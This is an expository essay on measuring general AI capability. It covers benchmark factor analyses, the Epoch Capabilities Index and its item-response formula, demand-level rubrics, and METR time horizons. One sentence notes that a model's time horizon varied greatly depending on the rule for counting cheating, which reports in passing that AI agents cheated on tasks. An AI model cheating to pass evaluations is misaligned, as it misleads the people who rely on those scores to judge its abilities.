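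Their results also suggest caution about ranking the best models. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of by average score, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there. But in the top 1%, which would be about 40 models, only one kept its place. Many entries on the leaderboard were variants of a few base models, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial systems. Still, they show that the ranking of the very best models, which risk assessors usually focus on, can be very uncertain even when the overall correlation is strong.

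### Is there more than one general ability?

Older studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since a factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests cover. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones. Zhu adds that the number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for deciding which ones are real.

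*AGC-Bench* (2026) tests six domains of creative work, which most collections of tests leave out. One factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation across 83 models, and it still accounts for 76.8% with a control for general capability. If the control works as intended, there is a broad creative ability that an average of mathematics and coding tests would partly miss.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the data behind its capability index. The first component captured about half of the variation and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they were good at using software tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

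Greg Burnham of Epoch AI uses this result to distinguish two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers pay to train all of them. AlphaGo, which could play Go and nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

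Burnham considers the Claude dimension weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and software tools, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such data might also improve other abilities.

Both explanations predict high correlations between existing benchmarks, but they differ on untested skills. In a deep world, a high general score is good evidence that a model is also capable at something nobody has measured. In a contingent world, it is good evidence only about skills that developers have reason to train. Burnham suggests testing which explanation is right by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training,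 so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

Krakauer's data provide tentative evidence that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Zhu's figure of 79% for July 2026 gives little sign that the general factor has collapsed, although he used different tests and models.

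### Failures between near neighbours

A model can also do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same, even when scores on the two tasks are highly correlated across models. For example, if half of each model's passing solutions fail a stricter test, every score halves but the ranking of the models stays the same.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether project maintainers would accept, or "merge", AI-written code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that pass a benchmark's automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.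 On this basis, a model that scores 60% would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the problems.

In METR's study, passing the benchmark's tests was not good evidence that a maintainer would want the code. METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. A human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainers and revises the code, but the AI agents had no chance to do so. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer models may do better.

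Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model from educational testing that helps explain such gaps. It assumes that each question requires certain skills and that a test-taker who has all of them will answer correctly except for an occasional slip. Someone who lacks even one can succeed only by guessing or taking a shortcut. Suppose that passing the tests requires finding the bug and writing code that works, while getting the code merged also requires following the project's conventions. If the chance of a slip is 5% and the chance of a lucky guess is 10%, a model with the first two skills but not the third will pass the tests 95% of the time and get its code merged 10% of the time.

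A merged change may not be a good one either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 merged changes, 18 produced the promised improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Tests accompanied 28 of the changes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show whether the change worked.

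Acceptance also depends on what reviewers think of AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how readily reviewers would accept code that had passed all automated checks. For changes that reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version than the human one, and only 21 were more willing. Their caution may be justified, but it means a low merge rate can reflect distrust as well as poor code. Passing tests, winning a maintainer's approval and making the software faster are different outcomes, and a score for one is an imperfect guide to the others.

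Games may provide another example. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) covers dozens of games and variants. On the stricter of its two measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on both checkers and a version with different goals, but zero on two versions with smaller boards, which ought to be easier. The small versions may differ in some other way that has little to do with playing strength, because on the other measure two much weaker models did better on them than on the normal board.

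A model's score may not generalise even to the same questions in different words. Jo and Wilson note that theories of human testing assume mistakes are random and so average out over many questions. Language models often make systematic mistakes that depend on wording or format, and benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question. A model's score can therefore be higher or lower than its average over other natural wordings, and adding more questions by the same writers may not correct this.

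### Burnham's case for narrow academic tests

In *Contra Benchmark Heterogeneity*, Burnham uses such failures to argue for narrow tests, but for a different reason from Vaintrob's. Ideally, a benchmark would predict success at some practical task. Academic tests do this for people in some fields, but we can't assume they do it for AI systems. Simulating the whole task would be the best solution, but it takes a lot of investment. Until such simulations exist, Burnham recommends keeping academic-style tests narrow, so that it remains clear what they measure.

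This argument holds even if narrow tests are no more reliable than broad ones. Suppose one model's score rises from 40% to 60% on a test of organic chemistry, and another model's score rises by the same amount on a test that mixes chemistry, law and visual puzzles. The first result shows which subject the model has improved in, but the second could come from any of the three areas, so it is less useful for deciding which practical tasks to examine next.

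One reply is that benchmarks correlate at 0.7 or more. If scores in chemistry, law and visual puzzles mostly rise together, combining them loses little information, and even a narrow test helps predict scores in the other subjects. Zhu's results support this, since an average of 11 benchmarks predicted scores on simulated paid work quite well.

But the reply does not answer Burnham's main concern. Zhu points out that his tests stay within one leaderboard and do not show whether the scores predict professional work. The correlations are between benchmarks, which share features that real work lacks, such as a clear question and a quick way to check the answer. Comparisons between AI models and people are even less reliable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single scale of difficulty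 fits both. An AI model and a person with the same score on a law exam may therefore differ greatly in how well they would advise a client.

The correlations also undermine part of Burnham's case. If a narrow chemistry score correlates strongly with scores in law and coding, a rise in it may come from a general improvement in the model and have little to do with chemistry. A narrow test has a clear subject, but its score doesn't show why the model improved. To find out, an assessor would have to compare the chemistry score with the model's scores in other subjects, which requires several narrow tests with separately reported results.

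## Broad metrics: test averages and capability indexes

Scores from 40 separate tests contain a lot of information, but a regulator who has to decide whether one model is more capable than another will probably want a single number. Lizka Vaintrob's third premise is that people are bad at making "natural" metrics of general ability (ones whose units already have a real-world meaning). Test scores have no such units, but a broad metric built from them could still rank models well or predict what they can do.

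### Whether a finite test can be general

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can stand for "general" vision or language ability, because every benchmark is finite, specific and tied to the setting in which it was made. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* picture book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold particular things, such as carrots, and its door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms from a popular collection of datasets without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

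A finite test can still represent a much larger domain. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who the voters are and can sample them more or less at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so the makers of a language benchmark can't take a random sample, and the usual margins of error don't apply. This objection is much weaker when someone can list the whole domain, such as all the bug reports filed for 12 software projects.

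Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and object mainly to calling them general. They also allow that a benchmark like GLUE could in principle test whether a system can apply what it learned about language in one task to another, which is a fairly well-defined kind of generality.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers say what their benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They found that:

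- 21.8% of the papers did not define what the benchmark was meant to measure.
- Of the definitions in the other papers, 47.8% were contested.
- 84% gave no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.
- 39.3% chose at least some of their tasks because the data were easy to get.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Together, the first two figures mean that only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. All these percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

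The review covers both broad and narrow benchmarks but does not compare them, so it doesn't show that broad ones are worse. But a missing definition is probably a bigger problem for a broad benchmark. Readers can see what a set of map-navigation puzzles tests, whereas "reasoning" could mean many things. For abilities with several parts, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately.

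ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of a broad claim resting on a limited set of tasks. The "AGI" in its name stands for artificial general intelligence, but its tasks resemble small video games in which the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

Raji and colleagues' objection applies here too, although they mostly leave games out of their discussion. Learning unfamiliar games without instructions is a much broader ability than playing Go, but even a perfect score shows only that a system can master games of this kind.

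The choice of harness also makes such a score harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness that every model uses, and 95% with one that its developer designed. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is more useful for assessing what a determined user could get out of the model, since that user would choose the best harness available. A broad index usually includes only one of the two scores.

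### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The simplest broad metric is an average of test scores, but it works only if every model takes the same tests. If one model averages 80% on five easy tests and another averages 40% on five hard ones, the averages don't show which is better. Using the same tests for many years doesn't solve the problem, because a test can't separate models that all score close to full marks or zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. At the other extreme, GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath.

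Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One advantage, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is that people can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. It also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the research paper, although Epoch AI controls the index.

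The method is a version of item response theory, a family of models that estimates ability and task difficulty together from successes and failures. Its formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- C is the capability of model m.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as C. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the slope of the benchmark. A steep slope means that a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score, which happens when the questions are all about equally hard.
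- σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The Elo formula uses the same curve.

Lewis gives an example with a slope of 1, in which one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it. The models are therefore 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

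The example takes the difficulty and slope as known, but in practice they have to be estimated from the same scores as the capabilities. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model B's score on the easy test puts its capability at 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, which places it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model C scored 73% on the hard test, which places it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. Models A and C are 4 units apart, even though they have no test in common.

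The comparison depends entirely on model B. Suppose B's developer had trained it on the easy test's questions, and B would have scored 73% without that training. Using the 73% score, the estimates would be 1 for B's capability, 2 for the hard test's difficulty and 3 for model C's capability. Contamination in B would therefore have raised the estimate for C, which never took the easy test.

Real data provide more links than this. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. They estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, starting with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjusted all the values together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.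 Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each estimate.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

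Benchmark scores help show what an ECI value means. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### How the curve sets the intervals

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale. Lewis objects that the intervals come from the choice of curve. The logistic curve is conventional, but other curves also rise smoothly from 0 to 100%, and they would give different capability gains for the same gain in score.

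The table compares two gains on one benchmark. For each curve, the capability needed to go from 50% to 73% counts as one step.

| Curve | From 50% to 73% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.11 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0 and 100% | 1 | 0.17 |

With the logistic curve, the last few points count as a much larger gain than the 23 points in the middle. The two gains are nearly equal with the normal curve, which comes from the bell-shaped distribution. With a straight line, the last few points count for about a sixth as much as the middle 23.

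Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Lewis notes that chess federations moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Benchmark scores are much less useful for choosing a curve because they are noisy near 0 and 100%, where the curves differ most. Ho and colleagues tried both the logistic curve and the cut-off line, and according to Lewis the two fitted almost equally well. In one comparison, the share of variation explained was 0.8641 for one and 0.8683 for the other.

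Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. He finds that models' ECI scores correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, so any reasonable curve would produce a similar chart. The choice of curve matters more for judging whether the latest gain was larger than the one before.

On the index, for instance, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later improvement less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are poor because those models have few benchmark scores. Lewis replies that the intervals between models on the index depend on modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Benchmark scores alone can't settle this because they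 don't measure how impressive a model is.

He also considers what would happen if the curve were right. If every benchmark also had the same slope, a one-unit gain would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every test, just as a 100-point Elo gain multiplies the odds of winning by the same amount against every opponent. The result would be a proper interval scale, but only for success at benchmark questions, which is rarely all that people want from a model. Its relation to mathematical or general ability could still be far from linear.

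### Benchmarks that change along with the models

The larger objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is that the measuring instrument keeps changing in response to the models. Suppose we measured progress by counting how many times a new model took first place. A company would add one point by releasing one large improvement after a year, but 100 points by releasing the same improvement in 100 small stages, which would make progress seem far faster.

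Lewis thinks benchmarks cause a subtler version of this problem. Researchers design them to distinguish current models, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks on which models haven't yet reached the top. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, models might still appear to improve at a steady rate.

The formula is supposed to prevent this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and slope separately from the models' capabilities. But it can do so only by assuming that the curve has the same basic shape on every benchmark. For example, it assumes that raising a score from 50% to 73% always takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark. Without this assumption, the data support only a ranking, because a scale with some parts stretched and others compressed would fit them just as well.

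The mix of subjects in the index also changes. In an example from Epoch AI, a model performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with an ECI of 160, but it does worse on other subjects and gets a general ECI of 155. If Epoch AI added several more mathematics benchmarks, the model's general ECI would probably move towards 160 even though the model had not changed.

This may have happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that from about April of that year the best models' capability grew by 0.69 units a year, compared with 0.35 before. One possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models later that year. But researchers also published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects reasoning models are best at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those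 of older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, in which case the formula has allowed for them correctly and the acceleration is real. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold increase, just below their twofold threshold.

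The data are also thin by the standards of human testing. Lewis notes that a test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and it reduces each benchmark to a single score. As a result, Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the weight of its questions in the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

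Using several scales instead of one avoids some of these problems but creates others. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has separate scales for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Its author finds that AI models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A single number would hide this difference. But four of the ten runs of the statistical fit reached a different solution, which shifted the estimated dates when models would overtake people by anything from a few months to several years.

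### How well the index predicts

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes what a model can do, but they defend the index as working reasonably well in practice. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% across those with more than 40. This is a limited test because they fitted the formula to the same scores. The errors were still informative, as Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

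In a harder test, the researchers used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which are not among its inputs. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks explained more than the index did, but none of them had results for more than 13 of the models.

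This is good evidence that a broad measure can predict something outside its own tests. The evidence is weaker than 85% suggests, because the models differ greatly in age. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the result doesn't show that the index would predict performance in legal or laboratory work equally well.

The researchers also checked whether the trend could have been used to forecast progress. A line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, probably because it did not account for reasoning models. By late 2025, the ten highest-ranked models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress at the recent rate of 0.55 units a year. A difference of a few places near the top may therefore mean very little.

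On this evidence, the premise that good general metrics are hard to make is right that meaningful units are hard to establish, but too pessimistic about ranking models. An assessor can use the ECI to conclude with some confidence that one model is generally more capable than another from two years earlier, but needs a second measurement to interpret the size of the difference.

A general index can rank models well overall and still barely cover the subject a regulator is worried about. The regulator in the opening example was worried about an attack on a power grid, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A high ECI would still be indirect evidence of cyber skill, because scores in most subjects rise together. To measure cyber capability, Epoch AI refitted the index with 34 additional benchmarks and published a separate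 Cyber ECI. It also publishes separate figures for mathematics and software engineering, which are close to the sets of narrow benchmarks that Vaintrob is more optimistic about.

Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. That score is correct for a buyer looking for a general assistant, but it is a dangerous error for a regulator, because a model that was excellent at designing toxins and poor at everything else would look harmless.

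Different versions of the index can also share a name. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted the method and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic's ECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The notes are a weak source, but any index that estimates models and benchmarks together would have this problem.

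### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* instead rates the questions before looking at how any model performs on them. It introduces 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

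GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the rubrics.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their makers say they measure. A collection of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't separate weak models from strong ones. Bean and colleagues had found that many papers don't clearly define what their benchmark tests, and this method gives evaluators a way to find out.

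To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences.

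This figure is much less sensitive to the mix of questions than an average is. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Adding other models to the study doesn't change the ability either, whereas new models and scores can shift every model's ECI slightly. The researchers treat the result as a ratio scale, but whether the levels are evenly spaced depends on how well they worded the rubrics. The method also still uses a logistic curve.

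The demand levels can also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale where the question demands 4, it will probably fail, however strong it is on the other scales. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict this from a question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

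They measured the predictions with a statistic called AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A benchmark average also gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same probability.

| Where the test questions came from | Demand levels | Word patterns | Fine-tuned language model |
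|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The "word patterns" program used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and the language model read the full text. On familiar tasks, the demand levels did as well as the language model. The language model took 300 hours to train for each model under study, while the simple program took four seconds. On new tasks, the demand levels did better than both alternatives. When the researchers held back entire benchmarks, the AUROC for demand levels fell to 0.75, and the AUROCs for the other two methods fell much further.

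An AUROC of 0.75 means the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order, so it isn't accurate enough to guarantee that a model will fail at a particular dangerous task. It does better at estimating overall success rates. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual rates by about four percentage points on average.

AUROC fell most on new benchmarks for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers blame gaps in their data, since the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain too few questions that the best models fail. Even at level 5, the best models succeeded fairly often. The most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so the shortage of hard questions would be worse for current systems.

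The questions are also text only. Few test spatial reasoning or social understanding, and hardly any require a model to act over many steps. An assessor could use the same rubrics to rate the demands of a cyberattack, but the prediction would be based mainly on how models answer exam questions.

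## Metrics in real-world units

Vaintrob worries less about her "natural" metrics, such as hours of work or profit, because anyone can understand the claim that a model can do a job that takes a programmer two hours. If such metrics were reliable and covered enough kinds of work, an assessor wouldn't have to choose between a trustworthy narrow measure and a vague broad one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

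The best-known natural metric is METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need for it, and publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

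METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, this gives two hours instead of the ordinary average of two and a half, so a single slow attempt has less influence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically tried each of the 228 tasks. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

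Next, the model attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits this curve to them:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time people took, h is the model's 50% horizon, and α sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is nearly the same formula as the ECI's. But the ECI has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR sets each task's difficulty by timing people, so its scale is in hours.

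Suppose a model's 50% horizon is two hours and α is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2.

| Time people need | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%, which in this example is about 24 minutes. The 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

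A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

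### How far the hours can be trusted

A task's length in hours depends on who is timed doing it. METR times hired professionals who are new to each project, so it advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the hired professionals on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so the same job could count as two hours or 12 minutes. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people timed were a very small and biased sample.

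This distorts the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every human time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would also be ten times too long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate.

A distortion that varies with task length is harder to dismiss. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to using human time as the measure of a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested how the two are related by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 models. They found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results left out of the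 fitting better than METR's method did. But they found human time a good guide to difficulty overall, and they don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, so Marcus's objection is right for tasks of about two to 30 minutes but mostly wrong for shorter and longer ones.

The scale is weakest at the top, where the newest models score. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only five of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of five such tasks, it would solve either at least four or at most one more than a third of the time. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task.

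METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times for the longest tasks are also less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these times are more likely to be guessed than measured. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The rule for counting cheating can matter more than any of this, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on the rule.

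The method gives more stable results for shorter time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has "getting harder to measure" in its title. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With longer tasks, METR should be able to place an upper limit on the best models again. But if it has to estimate the human times instead of measuring them, the scale will depend more on expert judgement.

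### Horizons in other kinds of work

A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how long a task the same model could manage in a law firm. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Horizons also grew exponentially in most of the other domains it examined.

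Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin lists differences that METR had already pointed out: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR found that performance drops substantially when scoring covers all of the work rather than only what an automatic test can check.

Data from inside AI companies now allow a comparison with real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from those shares, made by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two points.

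| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely moved, because success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are extrapolations from much harder tasks and could easily be wrong. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a similar result from more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

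Naam calculates that horizons estimated by converting benchmark-based ECI scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though Mythos Preview is older than some of the models OpenAI was using by October. Naam accepts that specialists may work up to ten times faster than the professionals METR hired. If OpenAI's estimates of task length refer to its own staff, this difference in speed could account for much of the gap.

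Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences in task length may explain some of the spread, but an assessor who knew only the overall time horizon would still badly misjudge how well the agents do at several of these activities.

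### Are hours a unit of capability?

Measuring a model's time horizon in hours doesn't make the hour a unit of capability. Lewis compares two successive versions of Claude, Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. The horizon rose by 426 minutes, so if capability is proportional to the horizon, this one step added more capability than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

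The example depends on a noisy estimate. Cotra gives the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, which would make the step only 25 minutes. Lewis says that on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But he finds the same oddity in an earlier pair with narrower intervals, Opus 4.1 and 4.5, so noise doesn't explain it.

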